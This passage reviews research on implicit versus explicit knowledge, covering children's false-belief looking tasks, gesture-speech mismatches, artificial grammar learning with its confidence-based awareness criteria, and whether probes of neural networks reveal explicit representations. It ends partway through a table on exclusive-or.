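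Other psychologists have argued that three-year-olds understand false belief explicitly but fail the standard question because it demands too much or because they misinterpret it. If so, a task without the question should reveal what they know. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts (2013) let children finish the story by moving a Duplo girl, and 80% took her to the box where she wrongly thought her bananas were.

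Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues, including Perner, repeated this task with 73 children aged 32 to 51 months in *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* (2019). They added a version in which the girl sees the bananas move, because a child who doesn't know what she wants might send her to an empty box for reasons unrelated to her belief. More than a third of the children never took her to either box. Among those who did, 58% chose correctly when her belief was false and 62% when it was true, neither reliably different from chance. Of the 24 children who chose a box in both versions, six were right both times and six were wrong both times. This failure to replicate removes some of the best evidence that children have explicit knowledge that their answers to the question don't show. It doesn't establish that their glances come from implicit knowledge.

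### How the prompted task has held up

Priewasser and colleagues cite a 2018 count in which all seven studies replicated correct looking just before the age of three. The later study by Barone and colleagues is more revealing because it included a condition that earlier experiments lacked. They tested 50 children of about three and 31 of about four. A bear came down one of two slides to fetch food, and the children had to catch her in a sieve. Before the bear set off, a puppet moved the food from one box to the other. In the new condition, the bear didn't see where the food was first put or that it was moved, so she had no belief about its location.

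| What the bear saw | Children who looked first towards the full box | Children who held the sieve on that side |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding and move (true belief) | 77% | 79% |
| Hiding only (false belief) | 43% | 46% |
| Neither (ignorance) | 51% | 65% |

The difference between true and false belief replicated clearly. But children in the false-belief condition chose at chance, although they should have favoured the empty box if they expected the bear to act on her mistake. Their looking was also much the same whether the bear was mistaken or ignorant. Barone and colleagues conclude that children probably track whether someone has seen what happened, and that they expect a person who saw it to succeed but have no particular expectation about one who did not. On this account, children represent that the bear lacks knowledge, but not what she believes.

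Chance performance could also occur if half the children understood belief and half didn't. The standard question should then have divided the children the same way, but it mostly didn't, although those who looked first towards the empty side did somewhat better on it. The sieve result is harder to explain, because children held the sieve on the full side more often when the bear was ignorant than when she was mistaken. The ignorance condition was also flawed, because the bear might have overheard the hiding from inside the house and children had to pick a slide even though there was no right choice.

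These results are also hard to reconcile with Dienes and Perner's account. Only the mistaken bear had seen the food go into a box, so if children habitually expect people to return to where they last saw something, they should have looked to the empty side for that bear but not for the ignorant one. A sample of 81 might have been too small to detect a small effect. Still, the best-replicated part of the finding is that children treat someone who saw the move differently from someone who did not, and this requires neither an understanding of belief nor an association with a particular place.

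### Silent scenes for younger children

Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argued that the ability to attribute false beliefs could be present long before the age of four. They reviewed tasks that infer infants' understanding from what they do spontaneously while watching a scene, without being asked anything. In some tasks, infants look longer when a person's action doesn't fit that person's belief. In others, they look ahead to where the person will reach. Several studies reported success in the second year of life.

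Many of these results have not replicated. In *Is implicit theory of mind a real and robust phenomenon?*, Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) used the original materials to try to reproduce the findings from four well-known anticipatory-looking tasks. They reproduced only one, and it disappeared when they removed confounds from the task. Performance on one task also did not predict performance on another, which is hard to explain if they all measure the same ability.

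Studies with children have been little more encouraging. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first to where the actor believed the ball was, which did not differ from chance. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports no link between children's first glance and their answer to an explicit question, though only 13 of the 20 children answered it. Kaltefleiter (2022) found above-chance looking in one false-belief condition and below-chance looking in another. Children could produce this pattern by looking at a particular place for reasons unrelated to belief, if that place was right in one condition and wrong in the other.

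Even the tasks that replicate may not test children's understanding of belief. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that children could pass some of them by tracking only what another person knows or doesn't know.

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of dozens of laboratories, therefore began with that simpler distinction. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They watched an animation in which one character chased another, who escaped through a forked tunnel, hid in a box at one exit and then moved to a box at the other. The chaser either watched the move or was away for all of the hiding. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, a dissertation by Zimmer (2025), a member of the collaboration,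 reports that the picture froze for four seconds after the chaser entered the tunnel, while eye-trackers recorded which exit people watched.

Adults looked towards the correct exit more when the chaser knew where to go. Toddlers looked towards it in both conditions, but more when the chaser was ignorant, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers had agreed in advance that a negative result would not justify a firm conclusion. They had designed the scenes to match a later comparison of true and false beliefs, so the hiding involved more steps than a test of knowledge needs. Toddlers might have lost track of them. The film did not reveal sensitivity to knowledge in toddlers, and the experiment did not include a false belief. A sample of this size might have supported the claim that infants understand belief, but these results do not.

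These failures imply little about the task that Clements and Perner devised. Their children were older, heard a story with a spoken prompt, and gave wrong answers that could be compared with their glances. Clements and Perner dated correct looking to just before the third birthday, so their results would predict failure at 18 or 24 months. By the same reasoning, seven successful replications with children of nearly three do not support the claims about infants. Both tasks are hard to interpret, because researchers must infer what a child expects from where the child looks, and then infer why the child expects it. A child who tracks only what other people have seen could pass many versions of either task.

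### Hands that differ from words

Children's gestures can also convey information their spoken answers leave out. In a conservation task, an experimenter pours water from a tall, thin glass into a short, wide one and asks whether the amount has changed. Younger children often say it has. Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986) found that some children who spoke only about the height of the containers indicated the width with their hands. These children were more likely to benefit from instruction than children whose gestures matched their words. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1988) found the same with arithmetic problems about equivalence.

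In *More gestures than answers* (2004), Pine, Messer and Nicola Lufkin looked for mismatches between speech and gesture in the videotapes of their balance-beam study. They first worked out what the gestures meant by watching 41 children who could balance every kind of beam and explain how. When these children talked about weight, they pinched their fingers together and moved the hand up and down over one end of the beam. They swept a hand outwards from the support when they talked about distance, and pointed to the middle of the beam when they mentioned it. The researchers then coded the other 99 children's speech without the picture and their gestures without the sound. Thirty-six of these children produced at least one mismatch, such as saying that a beam balanced "because it is in the middle" while making the gesture for weight.

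After watching an adult balance beams, 78% of the children with a mismatch moved up a level, compared with about half of the others. The benefit depended on whether the adult also asked the children to explain what they saw.

| | Gestures matched speech | At least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Moved up a level after only watching | 41% | 72% |
| Moved up a level after watching and explaining | 62% | 83% |
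| Extra uneven beams balanced after only watching | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Extra uneven beams balanced after watching and explaining | 1.65 | 1.67 |

*There were four uneven beams. The last two rows give the average gain.*

Mismatches predicted a large advantage among children who only watched. Among children who also explained, mismatches predicted no extra success with the beams, but these children began with more successes and may have had no beams left to improve on. The number of beams balanced is a more trustworthy measure than a child's level, which depends partly on speech.

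There are two reasons to be cautious about the coding. The second coder checked gestures that went with correct explanations, so the 98% agreement is weak evidence that coders can reliably spot a mismatch. And since one mismatch was enough, children who talked and gestured more had more chances to produce one. They may also have been the children who were most interested in the task.

### A lower level, or another code?

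Dienes and Perner suggested that a gesture may accompany a thought about reality that the child has not yet recognised as being about reality. The property would then be explicit, because the hand makes one movement for weight and another for distance, while factuality remains implicit. Church and Goldin-Meadow offered another interpretation in 1986. A new idea about space may be easier to show than to say, because hands can show height and width at once, whereas speech produces one word at a time. On this view, the child may hold the idea as explicitly as anything they say, but in a spatial code.

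Some evidence favours a difference in code. Pine and Messer cite a study in which children with language impairments expressed more sophisticated knowledge in gesture than in speech. These children have difficulty finding words, and there is no obvious reason this should stop them from treating an idea as a fact.

If mismatches belonged to one level of explicitness, they should be most common at a particular point in Karmiloff-Smith's sequence. Pine and Messer expected to find them mostly in children moving between levels. At the transition just below E3, 8 of 12 children produced a mismatch, but at the earlier transition only 2 of 8 did. Mismatches occurred at every level without a reliable overall pattern, though the numbers at some levels were small. Pine and Messer concluded that Karmiloff-Smith's E2, knowledge that is conscious but not yet in words, may accompany redescription throughout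 rather than form a level of its own. This proposal is reasonable, but gestures alone can't establish that the knowledge is conscious, and the researchers describe most gestures as made without awareness.

A more direct test is whether children can use the idea in a task that doesn't involve their hands. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998), in *Knowledge conveyed in gesture is not tied to the hands*, asked fourth-grade children to explain their solutions to mathematics problems, and identified the methods each child had shown only in gesture. When the children later rated possible solutions, they gave higher ratings to those from methods they had only gestured than to those from methods they had not expressed at all.

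The children could therefore use the knowledge behind those gestures when judging solutions, whereas the three-year-olds who bet on the wrong place could not use whatever made them look at the right one. The ratings do not show explicit factuality, however, because a child could rate a solution higher for looking familiar without thinking the method was correct. Bets would be a stricter measure, especially if children had to stake counters on a gestured method against the one they had just described in words.

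## Letter strings from a hidden grammar: measuring knowledge people do not know they have

Adults, unlike three-year-olds, can say after every judgement whether they knew the answer or were only guessing. Researchers have asked for such reports most often in artificial grammar learning, a task Arthur Reber introduced in 1967. People study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They usually do better than chance but struggle to explain how. Psychologists disagree about whether this knowledge is unconscious or whether their tests of awareness fail to detect it.

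### Learning rules that nobody mentioned

The rules usually form a finite-state grammar, which works like a small board game with lettered paths between the squares. Here is an invented example:

| From | Write | Move to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M | Square A |
| Start | V | Square B |
| Square A | T | Square A |
| Square A | V | Square B |
| Square B | X | Square A |
| Square B | R | Finish |

To make a string, the experimenter goes from start to finish, picking each path at random and writing down its letter. Moving to square A, going round the T path twice and leaving through square B produces MTTVR. The grammar can also produce VR, MVXVR and VXTVR, but it can't produce MTXVR, because no path out of square A has the letter X.

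Participants copy or memorise strings like these for a few minutes. The experimenter tells them only afterwards that the letters followed complex rules, without saying what the rules were, and asks them to judge whether new strings follow the same rules. Half of them do. In Reber's original experiment, people classified 69% of the new strings correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, add that the more strings people had studied, the more easily they memorised new ones from the same grammar.

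People can describe some of what they have learned, but not all of it. Dienes and Berry recount their 1991 experiment with Donald Broadbent, in which people classified 63% of strings correctly and then wrote down their rules as fully as they could. Applying those written rules to the strings gave only 53% correct. In a study by Mathews and colleagues, volunteers who had never seen the training strings followed instructions written by people who had. The volunteers did substantially better than chance but always worse than the writers. In *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues gave 30 people 480 strings each from one of two finite-state grammars and told them after every answer whether it was right. All 30 learned, but none could report any of the rules.

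### Knowing that a string is right and knowing why

Someone who judges whether a string is correct uses two kinds of knowledge. Judgement knowledge is knowing that this string is correct. Structural knowledge is knowing the regularity that makes it correct, and it may consist of rules, remembered strings, common pairs of letters or the strengths of connections in a network. A fluent speaker may hear that an article such as "the" is wrong but be unable to say why. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the speaker represents the attitude of knowing for the judgement but not for the structure behind it.

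Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, asked 25 people to report the basis of each judgement as they made it. "Guess" meant they might as well have flipped a coin. "Intuition" meant they had some confidence but no idea why they were right. "Rules" meant they could have stated a rule, and "memory" meant they remembered a training string or part of one.

| Reported basis | Judgement knowledge | Structural knowledge |
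|---|---|---|
| Guess | Unconscious | Unconscious |
| Intuition | Conscious | Unconscious |
| Rules or memory | Conscious | At least partly conscious |

*The table assumes that the answers are right more often than chance, since otherwise there is no knowledge to classify.*

People chose "guess" or "intuition" as the basis for 81% of their judgements, and their judgements were right more often than chance whichever basis they chose. Among those who used both halves of the scale, accuracy was 65% when they chose "guess" or "intuition" and 76% when they chose "rules" or "memory".

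People might describe their answers differently without having reached them differently, so Dienes and Scott also looked for differences in behaviour. Each string appeared twice, and people repeated their mistakes more often when they attributed their answers to rules or memory. Reber had predicted this because a person with a wrong rule will apply it again. Only ten people provided enough data for this comparison.

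In a second experiment, with 80 people, half searched for rules during training while the others memorised the strings. Half of each group also called out random numbers in time with a metronome. Neither searching for rules nor calling out numbers changed overall accuracy. But calling out numbers reduced the share of answers that people attributed to rules or memory from 49% to 40%, and searching for rules raised it from 40% to 50%. People who did both at once became less accurate when they relied on rules or memory. Accuracy for guesses and intuitions stayed at about 60% in every condition.

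This is fairly good evidence that the reports distinguish two kinds of structural knowledge, because the number task interfered with only one of them. However, several of the effects only just reached statistical significance, and two did so only in one-sided tests.

### Guesses that are right too often

Confidence ratings provide two further measures, both of judgement knowledge. The guessing criterion uses only the answers a person calls guesses. If more of these are right than chance would produce, the person knows something without knowing that they know it. The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence with accuracy over all the answers. If people are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, they can't tell their knowledge from their guesses. Researchers can make the same comparison for a language model.

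Suppose that someone judges 100 strings, half of which follow the rules:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a guess | 33 | 17 | 66% |
| Confident | 40 | 10 | 80% |

With no knowledge, this person would get about 25 of the 50 guesses right, and 33 or more right less than 2% of the time. The guessing criterion therefore indicates some implicit judgement knowledge. But the confident answers are 14 percentage points more accurate, and the correlation between being confident and being right is about 0.16 rather than zero. The person can therefore partly tell when they know, which indicates some explicit judgement knowledge. A 14-point gap from one person could easily be luck, so researchers look for it across many people.

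If we assume that every answer is either known or a coin flip, we can also estimate how much the person knows. Let k be the number of known answers among the 50 guesses. The person gets all of these right and half of the rest:

k + (50 − k)/2 = 33, so k = 16

The same calculation gives 30 known answers among the 50 confident ones. The person may not know the rules behind those 30, since all of them could be intuitions.

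Real data show a similar but weaker pattern. In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, answers given with 50% confidence, the lowest rating on the scale, were right 57% of the time. Average confidence was 69% for right answers and 66% for wrong ones, a small but reliable difference. *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995) reported earlier experiments in which guesses were substantially better than chance and, under some conditions, people were just as confident when wrong as when right. Dienes and Berry report that calling out random numbers during the test lowered accuracy only for answers in which people had some confidence. That result supports the guessing criterion, because if guesses were really hesitant conscious judgements, their accuracy should have fallen too.

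The assumption that chance is 50% also needs checking, because people who have never seen the training strings may prefer certain strings anyway. Researchers test untrained groups for this reason (*The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, 2003). Dienes and Scott dealt with the problem by training each person on one of two grammars and testing everyone on the same mixture of strings. A string that was correct for one group was incorrect for the other, so a shared preference would help one group as much as it hurt the other.

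The zero-correlation criterion can mislead in both directions. A participant might accept every string that ends in R and be right 65% of the time. Although they know the rule, they trust it equally on every string, so their confidence won't differ between right and wrong answers. Dienes and Perner therefore apply the criterion only where people respond more consistently to some strings than to others, and are more often right about the strings they answer consistently. That pattern suggests that their knowledge varies from string to string, so it makes sense to ask whether their confidence varies with it.

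Conversely, a person might notice that an answer came quickly and conclude that they knew it. Their confidence would then track their accuracy without any direct awareness of knowing. In *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, Dienes and Perner use this possibility to interpret experiments by Allwood and colleagues. After the usual short training, people's guesses beat chance. With much more practice and a different grammar, confidence matched accuracy closely and guesses fell to chance, though Allwood's group felt that the knowledge was much the same. People may have learned to read signs such as speed, or they may have become conscious of their judgements while their knowledge of the structure stayed unconscious, and confidence ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

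### Choosing a grammar on request

Another approach tests what people can do with their knowledge on purpose. Dienes, Altmann and colleagues trained people on two grammars, then told them to apply just one. They did so, with no detectable tendency to apply the other. Yet across the same set of experiments, people lacked knowledge of their own knowledge by both criteria. People seem able to choose which body of knowledge to use without being able to tell when their answers draw on it.

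Participants may not have needed two separate sets of rules. Dienes and Berry describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Dorken in which people pronounced the strings from one grammar and spelled out those from the other, then had to decide which grammar each test string came from. When a string fitted both, they tended to assign it to the spelling grammar if they had just spelled it and to the pronouncing grammar if they had just pronounced it. They were apparently relying on how familiar the string felt. A similar feeling might also let someone pick out "the strings I saw second", in which case voluntary control would need very little insight into structure.

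People's control over this knowledge also has limits. Dienes and Perner report that people classified a string faster when the strings on either side, which they had been told to ignore, had the same grammatical status. They evidently applied their knowledge to those strings without meaning to.

Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure tries to measure deliberate and automatic influences by setting them against each other. Suppose that people have to fill in a missing letter. Under the inclusion instruction, they try to follow the rules, and under the exclusion instruction, they try to break them. Let C be the probability that a person consciously knows which letter follows the rules, and A the probability that this letter comes to mind automatically. The person produces it with probability

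Inclusion = C + A(1 − C)

Exclusion = A(1 − C)

As with the flashed words that Debner and Jacoby told viewers to avoid, a rule-following letter slips through under exclusion only when it comes to mind and the person doesn't recognise it. If inclusion is 0.60 and exclusion is 0.30, then

C = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

A = 0.30 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.43

The figure of 0.43 reflects learning only if untrained people produce a rule-following letter less than 43% of the time. If they do so 25% of the time, for example, training has added an automatic influence.

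The equations assume that conscious knowledge always gives full control, that C and A are the same under both instructions, and that nobody can hold back an automatic influence. They also assume that C and A are independent, so that knowing a letter consciously makes it neither more nor less likely to come to mind automatically. The estimate of A depends heavily on this last assumption. The same data give A = 0.60 if every consciously known letter also comes to mind automatically, and A = 0.30 if none does. C stays at 0.30 in both cases, so the estimate of conscious knowledge is the safer of the two.

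The two-grammar experiment challenges the assumption that people can't hold back unconscious knowledge. Participants kept the unwanted grammar out of their answers, so Jacoby's logic would count their knowledge of it as conscious, but their confidence ratings suggested that much of what they knew was unconscious. In *Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?*, Fu, Dienes and Fu found a way to reconcile such results, using a task in which people learn the order of a series of events. When people could control their judgement knowledge, they also said that they had it, but they could exercise this control without being aware of the structure behind their judgements. On this evidence, success at exclusion shows that someone knows which response is correct, but not whether they know why.

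### Did the test ask about the right knowledge?

David Shanks and Mark St John argued in 1994 that a test of awareness has to meet two criteria before failing it counts as evidence that knowledge is unconscious. The information criterion requires the test to target the knowledge that produces the performance. The sensitivity criterion requires it to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Free description is not very sensitive, because people may leave out things they are unsure of or can't recall at that moment. Questions about the experimenter's grammar may fail the information criterion, because participants may have learned something simpler.

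In the small grammar above, for example, suppose a person remembers the eight permitted letter pairs (MT, MV, TT, TV, VX, VR, XT and XV) and knows that strings begin with M or V and end with R. This person can classify every string correctly but would have nothing to say if asked about squares and paths.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, found evidence that people learn pairs of letters. Their participants were very poor at rejecting strings made of permitted pairs in the wrong places, though better than chance. In another experiment, the pairs that people could consciously recognise seemed enough to explain their performance on the standard test. Dulany and colleagues had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and these marks predicted how accurately they classified the strings. Dienes and Berry accept that, for letter strings, there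 is no convincing case of knowledge that a well-designed direct test fails to reveal.

They don't accept that this makes the knowledge conscious. A person who recognises that "VX" is permitted may be guessing about the pair, just as they guess about whole strings, so a sensitive direct test can pick up unconscious knowledge as well as conscious knowledge. This reply is sound, but it makes the whole dispute depend on people's reports of their own confidence. It also needs evidence that recognising pairs feels like guessing, and Chan found evidence against this for one kind of material. When people rated pairs of symbols, their confidence increased with their accuracy.

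Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter went further and argued that psychology can do without unconscious knowledge of rules. In their view, the mind contains only conscious representations and the unconscious processes that produce them. Training makes letters that often occur together seem like units, and a new string made of such units is easier to take in. A participant can accept it because it seems familiar, without any unconscious representation of a rule. Consistent with this, participants in a study by Alamia and colleagues became clearly more accurate once they had a diagram of the grammar to consult, so they can't have been applying the whole grammar unconsciously before.

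People can also classify strings from the same grammar in a completely new set of letters, although less accurately, which they should not be able to do if they had learned only how particular letters go together. According to Dienes and Berry, people could do this after training on whole strings but not after training only on pairs. They may simply be recognizing patterns of repetition, since a doubled letter remains a doubled letter in any alphabet. Lavrova and Scolari (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars*, note that transfer seems to depend on such obvious features, especially repetitions at the start or end of a string.

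Even so, people may not know that they are using these features. Scott and Dienes, in *Knowledge applied to new domains*, tested people with new symbols or through a different sense, and found that answers people attributed to random selection were 60% correct, while those they attributed to conscious decisions were no better than chance. *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning* reports nearly the reverse for visual patterns. People who were aware of the structure could transfer it to new learning immediately, whereas the others could do so only after sleep. The tasks differ too much for either result to refute the other, but together they make it hard to treat transfer as a sign of either conscious or unconscious knowledge.

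Dienes and Perner disagree with Perruchet and Vinter largely about what to call a representation. Dienes and Perner count the strength of a connection between letters as one, while Perruchet and Vinter do so only if it enters conscious experience. Both sides can agree that people pick up regularities they can't state. The experiments bear more directly on whether people are aware of their judgements, and Perruchet and Vinter have less to say about why answers that feel like guesses are right so often.

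### People who only look unaware

A common way to study unconscious learning is to give everyone an awareness test, drop the people who pass and show that the rest still learned. Shanks argued in 2017 that this invites a statistical mistake called regression to the mean. Any score is partly luck. If we pick out people because they scored low, we pick out many who were unlucky, and they would probably score higher on a second test. The best estimate of a person's true score is

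average + reliability × (score − average)

where reliability, between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the test ranks the same people. Suppose that the average on an awareness test is 60%, chance is 50% and reliability is 0.5. For a person who scored exactly 50%, the best estimate is 60 + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = 55%. A group of such people would look unaware but would on average have some awareness, and this might be enough to explain their learning.

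Short awareness tests tend to be unreliable, but researchers still use them to separate aware from unaware participants. *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* (2026) tested 16 people on a link between a target and the ratio of moods in a display. Five people scored above the chance level of about 7%, averaging 14.3%. The overall average was 4.46%, which implies that the other eleven got nothing right. The learning effect was unchanged without the five who beat chance, and the researchers concluded that the learning was mainly implicit. But nine of the 16 had said they noticed a consistent link, so at least four of those nine remained in the "unaware" group.

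The guessing criterion selects answers instead of people, and has the same weakness. Imagine that nobody has any unconscious knowledge, so that true guesses are right 50% of the time and consciously known answers 80% of the time. If people mistakenly call some of their known answers guesses, and these make up a fifth of the "guesses", accuracy for the category will be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

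That is almost the 57% that Dienes and Scott found. More than half of the "guesses" would have to be mislabelled to reach the 66% in the invented example, so a large excess over chance is much harder to explain away than a small one. Noise in confidence ratings also pulls their correlation with accuracy towards zero. Unreliable ratings therefore tend to make knowledge look more implicit than it is on both criteria.

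Dienes and Scott have a partial reply to this objection. Participants also called most of their 50% confidence answers guesses, and where both reports agreed, accuracy was still 57%. A single reporting slip could not have produced these cases, though a person who misjudges their own state may well do so in both reports. The effects of the number task are a better reply. If guesses beat chance only because some were mislabelled conscious answers, anything that harmed conscious answers should have harmed the guesses too. But the expected harm would be small, and an experiment of this size could have missed it.

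Evidence from amnesic patients doesn't depend on confidence ratings. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire found that patients classified 63% of new strings correctly, close to the 67% for healthy people. When asked to recognise the strings they had studied, the patients scored 62% and the healthy people 72%. Apparently, people can learn a grammar nearly as well as usual with a poorer conscious memory of the examples. But the patients' recognition was well above chance, and judging whether a string fits the grammar may take less memory than recognising a particular string.

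Whittlesea and Dorken (1997), in a commentary also titled *Implicit learning*, would interpret such results differently. They argued that confident answers and guesses reflect two uses of knowledge for different purposes, not two kinds of knowledge. Carassa and Tirassa made a similar objection to Karmiloff-Smith's levels.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Lavrova and Scolari wanted to know how much the effect depends on memorising strings and hearing about rules. They had 64 students retype 50 strings in an "alien language" and then judge, without any mention of rules, whether new strings belonged to it. Accuracy was 54%, above chance but far below Reber's 69%. The students accepted 60% of the correct strings and rejected only 45% of the incorrect ones. When they gave their lowest confidence rating, they were right 52% of the time with a simple grammar and 49% with a complex one, so there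 was no sign of implicit knowledge by the guessing criterion.

The experiment did not find the effect, but this is only weak evidence against it. The least confident answer available was that a string "probably" belonged or didn't, so students could not report that they were purely guessing. They also showed very little knowledge to classify as implicit or explicit. With the simple grammar, accuracy was no higher for confident answers than for unsure ones, which would count as evidence of implicit knowledge by the zero-correlation criterion. The experiment does suggest that people learn much less from a few minutes of exposure when they aren't trying to remember anything.

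*Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations* (2026) applied Dienes and Scott's categories to rhythms. People called 24% of their answers guesses and 37% intuitions, and attributed 31% to memory and 8% to rules. Guesses and rule-based answers were better than chance, which is evidence of both implicit and explicit knowledge. Intuitions were not better than chance, even though an intuition is supposed to be a guess plus some awareness of being right and so should be at least as accurate as a guess. People in this experiment may have felt confident for reasons that had little to do with what they had learned.

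Lavrova and Scolari have since turned to a measure that requires no report, treating eye movements as involuntary signs of what a person has learned from a grammar (*Eye-movements Reveal Learning Inaccessible to Conscious Awareness*, 2026). As with children's glances during false-belief stories, researchers then have to work out what prompts the eye movements.

*Consciousness seeks simplicity* questions the reports that seem to reveal conscious knowledge. Participants in these experiments nearly always mention some fragment of a rule, which sceptics have taken as a sign that the learning was conscious. Using letters, faces and body movements, the researchers tested whether people construct these explanations afterwards for knowledge they can't inspect. They conclude that repetitions in a sequence can produce an illusion of awareness. Someone who says "I accepted it because of the double T"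 may be describing the string's most noticeable feature rather than what led them to accept it. Answers that people attribute to rules or memory would then overstate conscious structural knowledge, just as mislabelled guesses overstate unconscious structural knowledge.

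## Facts readable inside a neural network: can decoding assign a level?

Psychologists have to infer what a person represents from answers, glances and confidence ratings. Researchers who study an artificial network can record all its activations and train a probe to detect a particular fact. They disagree about whether a successful probe shows that the network knows the fact explicitly. The dispute goes back to the late 1980s and a small network that had learned about balance.

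### Knowledge in a network and knowledge for it

McClelland trained this network on problems about a balance scale with weights at various distances from the centre. Like the children Robert Siegler had studied, it first chose the side with more weights and only later took distance into account. Nobody gave it a rule for either stage. Training changed its connections by small amounts. Cleeremans (2014) points out in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing* that such gradual learning can produce long plateaus and then abrupt changes that look like stages.

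After hearing McClelland present the network at Oxford in 1987, Karmiloff-Smith told him that it might explain implicit knowledge, but that he had left out the more important part, redescription. She and the philosopher Andy Clark published the objection in 1993. In their view, a network has finished learning once it has good implicit representations, whereas a child then starts to redescribe them. Dennett (1993) quotes their contrast between knowledge "in the system" and knowledge "to the system" in *Learning and Labeling*, a commentary on their paper.

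*Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) describes a network, built by Geoffrey Hinton, that learned the family trees of an Italian and an English family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian or as a woman. After training, some hidden units responded to nationality, sex or age. An analyst could use these units to sort the names by nationality, but the network could use them only to find the right relative.

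Cleeremans calls knowledge implicit when it influences processing but lacks the properties it would need to become "an object of representation". Knowledge in connection weights is always implicit by this criterion, because nothing in an ordinary network reads the weights. He accepts that a stable pattern of activation can be explicit, as when some hidden units work as a face detector. But he still counts this only as knowledge in the network, because the network does not also represent the fact that it has a face detector.

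In Dienes and Perner's terms, Hinton's network may well make nationality explicit, since its units have different states for the two families and these states help it answer, but the attitude of knowing remains implicit. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's objection is therefore mainly about accessibility. Only one process can use the information, and only for one purpose.

Adele Abrahamsen replied in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* that knowledge can become more accessible without any new representation of it. She imagined a child called Paloma, who draws people by a practised routine and separately has concepts of a head, arms and legs. When asked to draw a man that does not exist, Paloma uses her concept of a leg to find the step for drawing one, and skips it. This requires a new process that can match concepts to parts of a routine, but not a second copy of the routine.

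Abrahamsen thought this was a simpler explanation than redescription. But she admitted that such a general process should improve many skills at once, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each skill develops separately. If Abrahamsen is right, a child or a network could move up a level without any change in the states that a probe reads.

### Networks that read other networks

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also looked for ways a network might redescribe what it had learned. They took one idea from Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, who simplified a trained network by removing its least important units. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested simplifying a copy and keeping the original, much as a child at E1 keeps the Level I procedure. Abrahamsen liked the suggestion but doubted it would be enough, because a simple network merges the steps of a procedure and removing units would not obviously separate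 them. She was also wary of cluster analysis, which groups activation patterns by similarity, because different algorithms group the same patterns differently.

Brook tried a type of network that adds hidden units as it learns and keeps the earlier ones. One network learned a version of Karmiloff-Smith's playroom game with French articles, and others learned to count and to compare small quantities. Learning one task sometimes helped with another, but in a follow-up with formal grammars, this benefit seemed to depend on the inputs looking similar. Recoded knowledge should also help when two tasks look different and share only their structure.

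Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units to recognise the ten digits. A second network received the activations of those five units and learned to reproduce the state of all 35 units in the first network. Within 50 to 100 passes through the digits, it did this better than the first network named the digits. In another simulation, the second network read 100 hidden units and bet high or low on whether the first network had named the digit correctly. Its bets were at chance around the 40th pass and then improved.

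These bets are weak evidence that the second network could tell right answers from wrong ones, because it mostly bet low early in training, when the first network was usually wrong, and high later, when the first network was usually right. Once the first network is right 95% of the time, a second network that always bets high will win 95% of its bets. A better test, like the zero-correlation criterion for people, would compare the bets on right and wrong answers at the same point in training. The second network also had no influence on how the first one recognised digits. It was in effect a probe, and a probe makes knowledge more accessible to a network only if some other process uses the result.

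Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, came closer to redescription. McClelland explains that a pattern of activation in their system sets the connection strengths of another network, which then plays a game. The pattern represents a whole strategy in a form that other networks can take as input. Lampinen trained a network on some games to turn the pattern for winning into the pattern for losing, and it could then do the same for other games. *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, contrasts it with systems that must build a new representation for every new task. In the 2020 experiments, transforming an old representation worked better than using only a verbal description of the new task.

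Another process could now operate on a strategy that previously could only be executed, which made the strategy more accessible. McClelland still thought this fell short of Karmiloff-Smith's idea. Karmiloff-Smith believed that learners redescribe their own knowledge without prompting, whereas Lampinen chose what the network should transform and trained it to do so.

### The cost of reading information

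*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) reports the cognitive scientist David Kirsh's 1990 claim that explicitness depends on how fast a process can get at information and use it. This criterion applies to both networks and people. Kirsh counted information as explicit if a process could extract it in constant time, that is, in a fixed number of steps. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but most readers have to work out the number from the phrase. Someone who has memorised the powers of five will recognise it at once, so explicitness depends partly on the reader.

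A linear probe is a cheap reader of this kind, since it always computes a single weighted sum. Exclusive-or is a simple example of information that it can't read. Take two units, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 or 1. The exclusive-or of the two is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. To get all four cases right, the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b would have to meet these conditions:

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Condition on the score |
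|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
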